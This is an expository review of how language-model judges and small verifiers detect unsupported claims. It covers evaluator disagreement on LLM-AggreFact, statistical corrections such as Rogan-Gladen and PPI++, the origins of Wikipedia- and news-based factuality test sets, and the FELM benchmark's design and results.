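An evaluator may treat two systems differently because of how its task is defined. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of language models working as a team, in which the judge counted a model's report of a teammate's mistake as a false statement. The frequency of these errors was correlated with the treatment under study, so they biased the comparison. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when scored in the same way, which suggests that a better judge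 would not have fixed it.

### Five evaluators on LLM-AggreFact

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) looked for such effects in five evaluators: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small verifiers from the MiniCheck family. They used LLM-AggreFact's validation data and split RAGTruth into its four parts, which gave 14 datasets. They treat "attributable" (supported) as the positive class, so their true positive rate is the pass rate and their true negative rate is the catch rate.

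The two best evaluators had almost equal scores. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4-turbo had 76.2%. Recalculating the averages over the 14 datasets reversed the order, with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B at 76.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 76.9%.

Yet the two often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia took all the claims that at least one of them flagged and measured the share that both flagged. This share was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. A developer studying a model's errors would therefore see different errors depending on which evaluator they used.

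Similar balanced accuracies also hid opposite trade-offs, for example on the datasets ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) and TofuEval-MediaSum (summaries of interviews).

| Dataset | Evaluator | Catch rate | Pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | GPT-4-turbo | 53% | 68% | 61% |
| ExpertQA | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | GPT-4-turbo | 41% | 96% | 69% |
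| TofuEval-MediaSum | MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 63% | 75% | 69% |

An evaluator can misestimate how often systems make errors. In TofuEval-MediaSum, people marked between 19% and 20% of each system's claims as unsupported. GPT-4-turbo's estimates of the systems' error rates were between 6% and 13%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's were between 30% and 36%. The formula for q predicts rates within these ranges, about 11% for GPT-4-turbo and 32% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

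Evaluators misjudge a system's error rate by more when one unsupported claim makes a whole summary count as wrong. For one system, people found an error in 49% of summaries, while GPT-4-turbo found one in 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa in 79%. A user could not correct an evaluator's estimates by a fixed amount, because the same evaluator could overstate error rates on one dataset and understate them on another.

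*Unequal treatment of models.* On the part of RAGTruth built from web search questions, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate at 8.0% when it was 1.9%, and the largest Llama 2 model's at 26.2% when it was 3.6%. These figures imply that its pass rate was at least 15 points lower for the Llama model, whatever its catch rates were. In the worked example, a drop of just over six points was enough to reverse the ranking.

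Godbole and Jia checked whether each evaluator found statistically significant differences between the same pairs of systems as the human labels did. They counted a pair as wrong if the evaluator missed a significant difference or found one that the labels did not show, so a wrong pair is not necessarily a reversed ranking. On the eight datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong.

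An evaluator's raw estimates can still give a misleading comparison between systems. In ExpertQA, two systems had true error rates of 16.7% and 20.3%, too close to separate reliably. GPT-4-turbo estimated the rates at 34.1% and 9.8%, which would convince most readers that the second system was far better.

Godbole and Jia's appendix records one case in which an evaluator reversed a significant difference between two models, although they write that none did. On the search questions, the largest Llama 2 model had a significantly lower error rate than Mistral-7B (3.6% against 8.4%). MiniCheck-RoBERTa's estimates were 32.3% for the Llama 2 model and 26.2% for Mistral-7B, a significant difference in the other direction.

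Godbole and Jia found that evaluators tended to accept claims that shared a lot of wording with the source document, whether or not the document supported them. They measured this overlap by calculating how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. The evaluators also wrongly flagged more supported claims when the wording differed from the document's. A model that rephrases its sources accurately could therefore score worse than one that copies them.

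Some small verifiers are biased against claims that draw on distant parts of a document. They can read only a few hundred words at once, so they split a long document into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports it. As a result, they can miss support that is spread over two chunks. Godbole and Jia isolated the effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with and without chunking. On long documents in WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources, chunking cut the pass rate from 84% to 63% and raised the catch rate only from 87% to 91%.

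The study covers at most six systems per dataset, which is few for judging rankings. It also assumes that the human labels are right, although *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) found that at least 6% of the samples in one of the underlying collections were mislabeled.

### What newer evaluators have changed

All five evaluators are now old, and the study's version of GPT-4-turbo dates from January 2024. No one appears to have repeated the whole study with evaluators from 2026, but newer work covers parts of it.

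Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen only slightly. On November 15, 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, and the top five systems were within a point of one another. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, reported 79.51% for it, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.5% to 80.5%. The gaps between the leading systems are small compared with that interval, so their order means little. On ExpertQA, the six leading published systems score between 59% and 61%, about the same as GPT-4-turbo did. Disputable labels may partly explain this lack of improvement.

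Evaluators with similar scores can make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. On 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, their balanced accuracies were 73.8% and 73.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-6 Astra caught 86% of the unsupported claims and passed 73% of the supported ones, while Jev caught 77% and passed 82%. Jev scored higher on both accuracy and macro-F1.

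By the paper's counts, the two models flagged 265 claims between them, and both flagged 190 of those, or 72%. In a rough comparison, that is more overlap than Godbole and Jia found on most datasets. However, 40% of the claims in this sample were unsupported, and overlap tends to be higher when unsupported claims are common.

GauntletScore also seems to have trouble with paraphrase. It passed only 65% of the supported claims in AggreFact-XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries that paraphrase heavily. It passed 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, where Hobbs and Hinson report that many of its mistakes came from rejecting fair paraphrases or objecting to trivial missing details. AI agents did that analysis, which covered only 30 errors.

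The evidence on rankings is less direct. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that VeriScore's verdicts matched the consensus of two human annotators on 84% of 300 claims. Checking claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered factual precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and changed which methods ranked highest.

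A second judge may not catch the first one's mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference. Two inexpensive judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, each agreed with people on 22 pairs and were wrong about the same one. These judges compared answers for overall preference, so the result may not apply to factuality.

### Correcting the scores

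If s and t are known, solving the formula for p recovers the true error rate:

p = (q + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.205 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The formula requires s + t to be greater than 1, meaning the evaluator does better than guessing, and the catch and pass rates on the new text to match those measured on a labeled calibration set. The share of false items can differ between the new text and the calibration set.

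*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to a different task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. The correction for the full set of 65,704 pairs assumes that these rates hold across that set.

Small errors in s and t can change the estimate substantially. In the example, if the calibration set gives a pass rate of 0.88 instead of 0.85, the estimate for model A rises from 10% to almost 15%. If it gives 0.82, the estimate falls to about 5%. Errors of three points are common with 140 correct items in the calibration set.

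Lee and colleagues calculated that, in one case, a judge with a catch rate of 70% and a pass rate of 90% would need about 200 labeled answers to narrow the 95% confidence interval to ten points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. People could instead label a random sample of the model's answers and count the errors directly. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, the correction makes better use of the same number of labels only if the judge is very good. Assuming the catch and pass rates are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the answers are wrong, and about 93% when one in ten is wrong.

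Reusing s and t from another model is even riskier. Godbole and Jia measured the rates on one system's claims and used them to correct the scores of five others. The table gives the average error in the estimated rates, in percentage points, for the four parts of RAGTruth. The last column shows an alternative method, adjusting the score at which the evaluator accepts a claim until the share of claims it flags matches the labels.

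| Source of the text | No correction | Formula | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four. It did especially badly, with an average error of 65.6 points, when GPT-3.5-turbo supplied the calibration claims for the CNN and Daily Mail news. Fewer than 1% of those claims were unsupported, too few to measure the catch rate. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors. Adjusting the threshold worked better, but it requires an evaluator that gives a score as well as a verdict.

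A correction can also make a wrong ranking look more certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction formula, applied with the same rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points. The confidence intervals for both estimates excluded a lead for Gemma. The judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

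Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true margin. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's catch and pass rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are low or differ between models.

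## Why early tests centred on Wikipedia and news summaries

An evaluator's catch and pass rates apply only to text that resembles the test set. Until 2023, test sets usually contained either short claims about well-known subjects, which the evaluator compared with Wikipedia, or machine-written summaries, which it compared with news articles. Researchers had good practical reasons for these choices, but the results show little about how an evaluator handles a wrong calculation or an invented citation.

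### Claims from Wikipedia

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test set of the same name, with 185,445 short claims written by people rather than language models. Annotators turned sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages into claims, then altered the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and recorded the evidence. For example, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai".

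Annotators writing false claims for FEVER often added a negation, so a word such as "not" was a strong hint that the label was "refuted". *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) reports that a system that read only the claims did as well as one that also read the evidence. A good score on FEVER therefore doesn't prove that an evaluator checks claims against evidence.

WiCE is often grouped with FEVER, but it uses Wikipedia differently. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) checks sentences written by Wikipedia's editors against the web articles those sentences cite. Each item pairs one sentence with about 120 sentences of evidence, and GPT-3.5 split each Wikipedia sentence into three smaller claims on average. In samples of 50 claims from each set, 68% of WiCE's claims required some inference from the evidence, compared with 24% of FEVER's. Part of this difference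 arose because Kamoi and colleagues had removed sentences that an older model classified as fully supported.

### Summaries of news articles

The news tests did use text written by models, but the models were specialized summarizers from before ChatGPT and wrote a few sentences at most.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained an evaluator called FactCC on artificial errors, such as swapped names and numbers. They tested it on 503 sentences that they had collected from real summarizers and labeled themselves. In one example of the errors they were looking for, a summarizer confused a mother with her son and called her a "quadriplegic man".

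In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) collected crowd workers' labels for 474 summaries to test QAGS, an evaluator that asks the same questions of the summary and the article and compares the answers. One summary of a rugby match names Kevin Sinfield as the player who scored his first try of the season, but according to the article it was Joel Moon.

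For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people rate 16 models' summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 5. One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, and a model wrote that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". Experts gave this summary an average of 2.0 for consistency with the article, while crowd workers gave it 3.4.

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov had annotators label 2,250 summaries sentence by sentence and also record the type of each error. Their guide to the error types uses a short text about the approval of an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that a COVID-19 vaccine was approved that year names the wrong vaccine. A summary adding that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is also wrong, even if the addition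 is true, because the text doesn't mention it and Pagnoni and colleagues treat the article as the whole "world".

All four sets therefore test grounding. They also test a different skill from FEVER, at least for the small models of the time. A model that Kryściński and colleagues trained on FEVER had a balanced accuracy of 52% on their news sentences, barely better than guessing, while FactCC reached 74%.

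### Eleven tests in one format, and errors on request

*TRUE* (2022) converted eleven existing datasets to one format, in which each item has a text, a source and a yes-or-no label for whether the text is consistent with the source. Some of the label conversions were strict, such as counting a SummEval summary as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5. Five of the datasets contain news summaries, including those from QAGS, FRANK and SummEval. The other six contain claims, chatbot replies and paraphrases based on Wikipedia text, and supply about 95% of the roughly 105,000 items.

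The paper also argues for testing grounding instead of truth, because whether a statement is true of the real world depends on the knowledge and beliefs of the person judging, while whether it agrees with a given text is better defined. Testing grounding makes labeling easier, but an evaluator can score perfectly on all eleven sets without having to decide whether a source is right.

*HaluEval* was one of the first large test sets with text from ChatGPT. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to write 30,000 planted errors, divided equally among question answering, dialogue and news summaries. For each item, they gave it the correct answer and told it to write a plausible false one. When asked which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, for example, it was supposed to replace the correct answer, U.S. Highway 60, with U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of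 each answer and picked the more convincing one.

ChatGPT made these errors on request, and they may differ from those it makes by accident. HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT answers to general requests, and human labelers found hallucinations in 977 of them. As the evaluator, ChatGPT judged 79.4% of these answers correctly. This is higher than its 62.6% on question answering, but slightly lower than the 80.5% it would have scored by accepting every answer.

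### The case for Wikipedia

Wikipedia is free, covers millions of subjects and is accurate enough for most purposes. Researchers can also work from a fixed copy. Thorne and colleagues used one from June 2017, so anyone who doubts a label can check the same text the annotators saw. A fixed copy also gives the label "not enough info" a clear meaning, because the evidence can only come from that copy.

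FEVER's labels also took little time and no special expertise to produce. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim, about half the time HalluHard's postgraduates needed. Most FEVER claims are quick to check because one passage settles them. *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart to FEVER, reports that 87% of FEVER's claims need only a single Wikipedia page. One exception is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, which requires one page to show that the riots were in Los Angeles County and another for the county's population rank.

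News summaries offered similar advantages. Each came with its source article, so nobody had to search for evidence, and researchers could reuse summaries that other teams had already generated.

Wikipedia has weaknesses as a standard of truth, however. It sometimes contradicts itself. Thorne and colleagues, for example, found Pakistan listed as both the 41st and the 42nd largest economy. Its citations don't always support its sentences either. In WiCE's development set, the cited articles fully supported only 33% of them. That figure would be higher without the filtering, and a sentence can be true even if its citation is poor, but the low rate is a reason not to treat every sentence as established fact. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

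A less obvious problem is that FEVER's annotators started with sentences already in Wikipedia, so evidence about the subject was nearly always available. Evidence is less reliably available when a chatbot answers whatever its users ask.

### What a lookup leaves out

The statements in this table are all false, but looking them up in Wikipedia would not show it.

| Kind of error | False statement | Why a lookup fails |
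|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in several steps | "Anna finished before Ben, and Ben finished before Carla, so Carla won." | No page covers the race. The evaluator has to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. |
| Calculation | "With 25% off, an $80 coat costs $55." | Wikipedia explains percentages, but the evaluator has to work out the price ($60). |
| Invented citation | "Lind and Moe's 2019 paper 'Naps and Memory in Night Nurses' found that naps improve recall." (There is no such paper.) | Wikipedia doesn't mention most real papers either, so finding nothing proves little. |
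| Recommendation | "*Fluent Python* is the best first book for someone who has never programmed." (It is for people who already use Python.) | An encyclopedia seldom describes which readers a book suits. |
| Fact that changes | "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union." | The 2017 copy used for FEVER supports the claim, which stopped being true in 2020. |
| Rare or local fact | "The Elm Street library opens at 8 on Saturdays." (It opens at 10.) | Wikipedia doesn't list the opening hours of branch libraries. |
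| Conclusion from many sources | "Every trial of this drug found that it shortens colds." (Two of the nine trials found no effect.) | A passage about one successful trial seems to support the claim. The evaluator has to find the other eight. |

Some of these gaps come from the habit of checking one claim against one passage, rather than from Wikipedia itself. The University of Pennsylvania's *MoNaCo* (2026) asks language models questions that they have to answer from an average of 43 Wikipedia sentences, tables or lists, with a median of 12. VitaminC, one of the sets in TRUE, uses Wikipedia's edit history. Its annotators wrote claims that a page supports before an edit and refutes afterwards, or the reverse. Kamoi and colleagues found that 30% of a small sample of VitaminC's claims involved calculating or comparing numbers. Wikipedia can therefore support tests of change over time, simple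 arithmetic and combining evidence. It is much less useful for opening hours or for a chain of reasoning about three runners.

### How much earlier work neglected

*FELM*, which covers five domains, argues that earlier tests focused on summaries, on knowledge that Wikipedia could verify, and on text from weaker models. This is broadly right, but its comparison with earlier sets is too harsh in places. It lists FactCC's text as synthetic, although only the training data was. It describes HaluEval as covering question answering and news, omitting its 5,000 answers to general requests. It also counts WiCE among the sets that Wikipedia can verify, although WiCE's evidence comes from other websites.

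Researchers had also built datasets on other subjects. Thorne and colleagues mention a set of 106 claims from fact-checking websites such as PolitiFact, published in 2014, and a larger one from 2017 with 12,800. They explain that such sets were hard to use because the journalists' reasons and sources were not in a form that a program could read. Researchers experimenting on the larger set classified claims by their wording and by who had made them, without using the evidence. Another set from 2017 had 412 statements from high-school exams, to be checked against Wikipedia and history textbooks.

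SciFact, released in 2020, tests the checking of scientific claims. It contains about 1,400 claims written by experts, and an evaluator checks each one against the abstracts of research papers. The task requires understanding technical findings, but it still involves comparing a short claim with a short text.

For reasoning, the main exception is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in May 2023, a few months before FELM. It contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI collected the labels to train a model that scores reasoning steps, which is a kind of evaluator.

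*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that scoring the text a model generates favors common facts over rare ones, because models tend to write about common facts. Its method, FACTOR, takes sentences from a collection of true text and uses InstructGPT to write three false versions of each. In one example, a judge takes office in 1987 instead of 1985. A model passes if it assigns the true sentence a higher probability than all three false ones. This tests the model's own knowledge, not its skill as an evaluator. Most of the items still came from Wikipedia (2,994) and Reuters news (1,036). Only 236 came from experts' questions, the part intended for rare facts.

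Claims about science, politics and mathematics had tests before FELM, but each subject had a separate test with its own format and labels. None of the sets described here treats invented citations or recommendations as a category, or compares evaluators on ordinary chatbot answers across several subjects with the errors marked. HaluEval's 5,000 general answers come closest, since labelers marked the false passages, but Li and colleagues selected requests to which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers. A successor, HaluEval 2.0 (2024), added questions on biomedicine, finance, science and education, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

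### Why newer tests still use Wikipedia

Newer tests of models' knowledge still rely on Wikipedia, partly because developers are widely assumed to train large language models on it, a reason that didn't apply to FEVER. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a part called FACTS Parametric, in which models answer 2,104 questions from memory. Every answer has to appear in Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests that a model failed to retain or recall something in its training data. Without this rule, the fact might never have been in that data.

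Cheng and colleagues had three annotators check each answer against the wider web, and a question was eligible only if they could also find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. This avoids some of the problems with relying on a single source. The questions are difficult because Cheng and colleagues favored less popular topics and kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly.

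FACTS Search, another part of the same suite, tests how well models use a search engine, so the argument about training data doesn't apply to it. Yet 1,200 of its 1,884 questions also come from Wikipedia, probably for convenience, since a program can generate questions by linking facts from different pages.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) based the 9,045 questions in *ListQA* on Wikipedia tables. They too cite Wikipedia's presence in training data, and add that tables suit questions with several answers and that a public source gives everyone equal access. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024 with him as both performer and choreographer. The answer is a list of three songs. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, scored 34.6 out of 100 from memory and 84.7 when it could read the relevant page, so most of its errors came from missing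 knowledge.

The dates in the question keep the answer from changing, so the test stays usable for longer but doesn't cover facts that change. 78% of the questions concern the United States. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 reference answers and found errors in only 1.7%, but they checked each answer against the Wikipedia table it came from, so they couldn't detect mistakes in Wikipedia itself. If a table omits a nomination, a model that correctly includes it loses points.

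These drawbacks may be acceptable in a test of memory. They matter more in a test of an evaluator, because requiring every answer to appear in Wikipedia guarantees that the evidence exists and is easy to find. In ordinary use, an evaluator also has to handle claims that no Wikipedia page covers.

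## FELM: testing evaluators in five domains

Chen and colleagues built FELM (Factuality Evaluation of large Language Models) to test evaluators on the kinds of answers missing from the Wikipedia and news sets. People judged every segment of its 847 ChatGPT answers, which cover five domains: world knowledge, science and technology, writing and recommendation, mathematics, and reasoning.

Three principles guided FELM's design. The errors are ones that ChatGPT made while trying to answer properly, unlike HaluEval's planted errors. FELM defines factuality broadly, so a wrong calculation, an invented citation or a faulty inference counts as an error, as does a wrong date. It labels segments of the original answer because Chen and colleagues reasoned that users want to see which part of the text is wrong, and a rewritten claim doesn't correspond to any particular part.

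### Building the test set

The questions came from Twitter, the question-and-answer site Quora, existing benchmarks, ChatGPT itself and the researchers. Many were chosen to be hard. Most of the reasoning questions are grade-school word problems that text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, had got wrong, and Chen and colleagues picked most of the mathematics questions in the same way. Some of the other questions came from online collections of ChatGPT's failures. The errors are real, but because of this selection their frequency is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT erred in ordinary use.

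A standard program split most answers at sentence boundaries. Answers in mathematics and recommendation often contain formulas or lists, so ChatGPT split those, with instructions that the segments together must exactly match the original text.

Chen and colleagues first tried crowd workers as annotators, but the quality was too low, so they used six experts instead, including some of the paper's authors. Two experts judged each answer. For every false segment, they explained the problem and chose one of four error types. They also recorded links to the web pages they had relied on. One author then reviewed each answer and settled disagreements in discussion with the two annotators, and a final reviewer checked the whole set.

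| Error type | False segment | Annotators' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Barbara Liskov was the first woman to receive a Ph.D. in computer science, in 1968. | Mary Kenneth Keller received hers in 1965. |
| Reasoning | Of "inch", "kilogram", "centimeter" and "yard", the odd one out is "yard". | It is "kilogram", the only unit of mass. |
| Fooled | There is no reason to worry that New Year's Day 2023 falls on Friday the 13th. | New Year's Day is January 1. ChatGPT accepted a false premise in the question. |
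| Irrelevant | *Python Crash Course* by Eric Matthes (in a list of online courses) | It is a book. |

The next table gives the size of each domain and how often the two annotators agreed on a segment before any discussion.

| Domain | Answers | Answers with an error | Segments | False segments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 184 | 46.2% | 532 | 147 | 81.5% |
| Science and technology | 125 | 31.2% | 683 | 101 | 87.7% |
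| Writing and recommendation | 136 | 34.6% | 1,586 | 267 | 96.6% |
| Mathematics | 194 | 33.0% | 599 | 122 | 94.2% |
| Reasoning | 208 | 22.6% | 1,025 | 148 | 94.5% |
| All | 847 | 33.3% | 4,425 | 785 | 91.3% |

The figures here come from the paper's tables. Its running text has smaller totals (817 answers and 3,948 segments), probably left over from an earlier version, and some of the results in the text also differ from the tables.

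Agreement was lowest for world knowledge, the domain most like the earlier Wikipedia tests. FEVER's annotators worked from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, whereas FELM's had to find their own evidence and decide which websites to trust. Science and technology may have been just as difficult. If two annotators each marked a random 15% of segments as false, they would still agree on about 75% of all segments, because both would mark most segments "correct". Of the possible improvement over this chance agreement, FELM's annotators achieved about half in both science and world knowledge, and about 80% or more in the other three domains.

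### The evaluators and their scores

Chen and colleagues tested three models as evaluators: Vicuna-33B, which is an open model, and the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model received the question and a numbered list of segments, and had to return the numbers of those with errors. It did this in four conditions:

- *Bare prompt.* The model saw only instructions, one worked example, the question and the segments.
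- *Step-by-step reasoning.* It wrote out its reasoning before giving the verdict.
- *Reference links.* It also saw the addresses of the pages the annotators had used, but not the pages themselves.
- *Retrieved text.* It also saw passages from those pages, which a word-matching program had selected.

The mathematics and reasoning domains have no reference links, so the averages for the last two conditions reuse the bare-prompt results there.

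In a second version of the test, the evaluator judged claims extracted from the segments. A segment counted as false if the evaluator flagged any of its claims, and an answer counted as false if it contained a false segment. The table gives F1 for detecting errors, as a percentage. The last row gives the F1 of an evaluator that flags everything, calculated from the share of false items.

| Model | Condition | Segments, judged directly | Segments, judged by claim | Answers, judged by segment | Answers, judged by claim |
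|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | Bare prompt | 28.9 | 32.5 | 47.8 | 49.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | Reasoning | 25.8 | 29.5 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | Links | 27.7 | 32.1 | 46.4 | 48.6 |
| Vicuna-33B | Retrieved text | 29.4 | 32.2 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| ChatGPT | Bare prompt | 4.9 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT | Reasoning | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| ChatGPT | Links | 7.4 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 23.7 |
| ChatGPT | Retrieved text | 15.7 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
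| GPT-4 | Bare prompt | 35.4 | 33.1 | 48.3 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4 | Reasoning | 42.0 | 31.7 | 53.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4 | Links | 45.0 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4 | Retrieved text | 48.3 | 46.0 | 56.9 | 55.7 |
| Flagging everything | – | 30.1 | 30.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With a bare prompt, Vicuna flagged about 72% of all segments, so its scores were close to those for flagging everything, though far higher than ChatGPT's. Only 18.0% of its flags were right, about what random flagging would achieve, since 17.7% of the segments are false. ChatGPT flagged too few segments, roughly 150 of the 4,425, and only about 23 of those were false. Balanced accuracy was 50.6% for Vicuna and 49.7% for ChatGPT, so neither could distinguish true segments from false ones.

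Chen and colleagues point out that Vicuna's balanced accuracy is near random, but the leaderboard on the *FELM* project page ranks models by F1. It lists each model's best result, which puts Vicuna seven points ahead of ChatGPT (32.5 against 25.5), although their balanced accuracies were 56.5% and 55.9%.

GPT-4 had some skill but missed most of the false segments. With a bare prompt, it caught 24% of them and passed 97% of the correct ones. Retrieved text gave its best result, raising the catch rate to 39% and lowering the pass rate only to 95%, for a balanced accuracy of 67.1%. On whole answers with a bare prompt, its balanced accuracy of 63.8% was well above chance, but its F1 of 48.3 was lower than the 50.0 for flagging everything. F1 therefore overstated Vicuna's skill and understated GPT-4's.

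The average also conceals large differences between domains. These are GPT-4's F1 scores on segments it judged directly.

| Domain | Flagging everything | Bare prompt | Reasoning | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 43 | 40.2 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Science and technology | 26 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 34.7 |
| Writing and recommendation | 29 | 22.3 | 26.2 | 52.2 |
| Mathematics | 34 | 38.1 | 38.4 | – |
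| Reasoning | 25 | 51.9 | 63.8 | – |

With a bare prompt, GPT-4 beat the score from flagging everything only in mathematics and reasoning, where the question usually contains everything needed to check the answer. The other three domains require outside facts, and retrieved text helped in all of them. The gain was largest in writing and recommendation, though the paper's text describes it as a domain where no method worked well.

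Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 most on reasoning questions and world knowledge, and hardly at all in mathematics. It made ChatGPT slightly worse. When Chen and colleagues ran ChatGPT nine times per answer and took a majority vote, its F1 with reasoning rose from 3.8 to 7.0 on segments and from 11.0 to 23.1 on answers, both still very low. They report limiting the output for these judgments to 100 tokens, or about 75 words. If that limit covered the reasoning as well as the verdict, it left little room to discuss an answer with a dozen segments.

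Later papers tend to oversimplify these results. Retrieved text left Vicuna's balanced accuracy on directly judged segments unchanged at 50.6%, and step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's F1 when it judged claims. Yet *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports that FELM found that retrieval helped consistently and that reasoning helped only the stronger model.

### Judging segments or claims

Early in the paper, Chen and colleagues say that claim-based evaluators are the most effective. Their results support this for Vicuna and ChatGPT, but GPT-4 scored higher in every condition when it judged segments directly.

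Splitting a segment into claims gives the evaluator more chances to flag it. If an evaluator wrongly flags 3% of true claims, a segment with four true claims has about an 11% chance of being flagged. The chance of catching a false segment rises in a similar way. ChatGPT had flagged almost nothing, and splitting raised its catch rate with a bare prompt from 2.9% to 8.3%. Its F1 more than doubled, but its balanced accuracy rose by only one point, to 50.7%, so the change was mostly that it flagged more often. With retrieved text, balanced accuracy rose somewhat more, from 53.1% to 55.9%, perhaps because a short claim is easier to compare with a passage.

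With a bare prompt, GPT-4's loss from judging claims instead of segments came almost entirely from writing and recommendation, where its F1 fell from 22.3 to 7.3. Its F1 rose from 19.7 to 28.8 in science and barely changed in world knowledge. In writing and recommendation, GPT-4 flagged about 38 segments as false when it judged segments, and 34 of them were false. When it judged claims, it flagged about 133, and only about 15 were false.

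Chen and colleagues don't explain this drop, but two causes seem likely. These answers average 12 segments each, so splitting them produces many claims and many chances for false alarms. Splitting can also remove the error. For example, the claim "*Python Crash Course* is by Eric Matthes" is true, but the answer wrongly offered the book as a course. Neither cause fully explains why GPT-4's flags were right less often than random flags would have been (11% against 17%). The procedure may also have been faulty, for example in how it matched claims back to their segments.

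In mathematics and reasoning, Chen and colleagues did not use claims, because each step depends on the ones before it. For example, a solution might say "Tom has 3 boxes of 8 pencils, so he has 24. He gives away 6, so he has 18 left." Nobody can check "Tom has 18 pencils left" without knowing how many he had and how many he gave away. A standalone version would have to repeat the whole problem, so it would no longer be a short claim.

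*ElementCheck* (2026) also gives a reason not to split sentences into claims. It describes an evaluator that judges the elements of a sentence instead. On the same 2,468 sentences, this evaluator's balanced accuracy across three verdicts was 5.4 points higher than VeriScore's and 9.2 points higher than that of FastFact, another evaluator. The evaluators also retrieved evidence differently, which may explain part of the gap.

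### Is a faulty inference a factual error?

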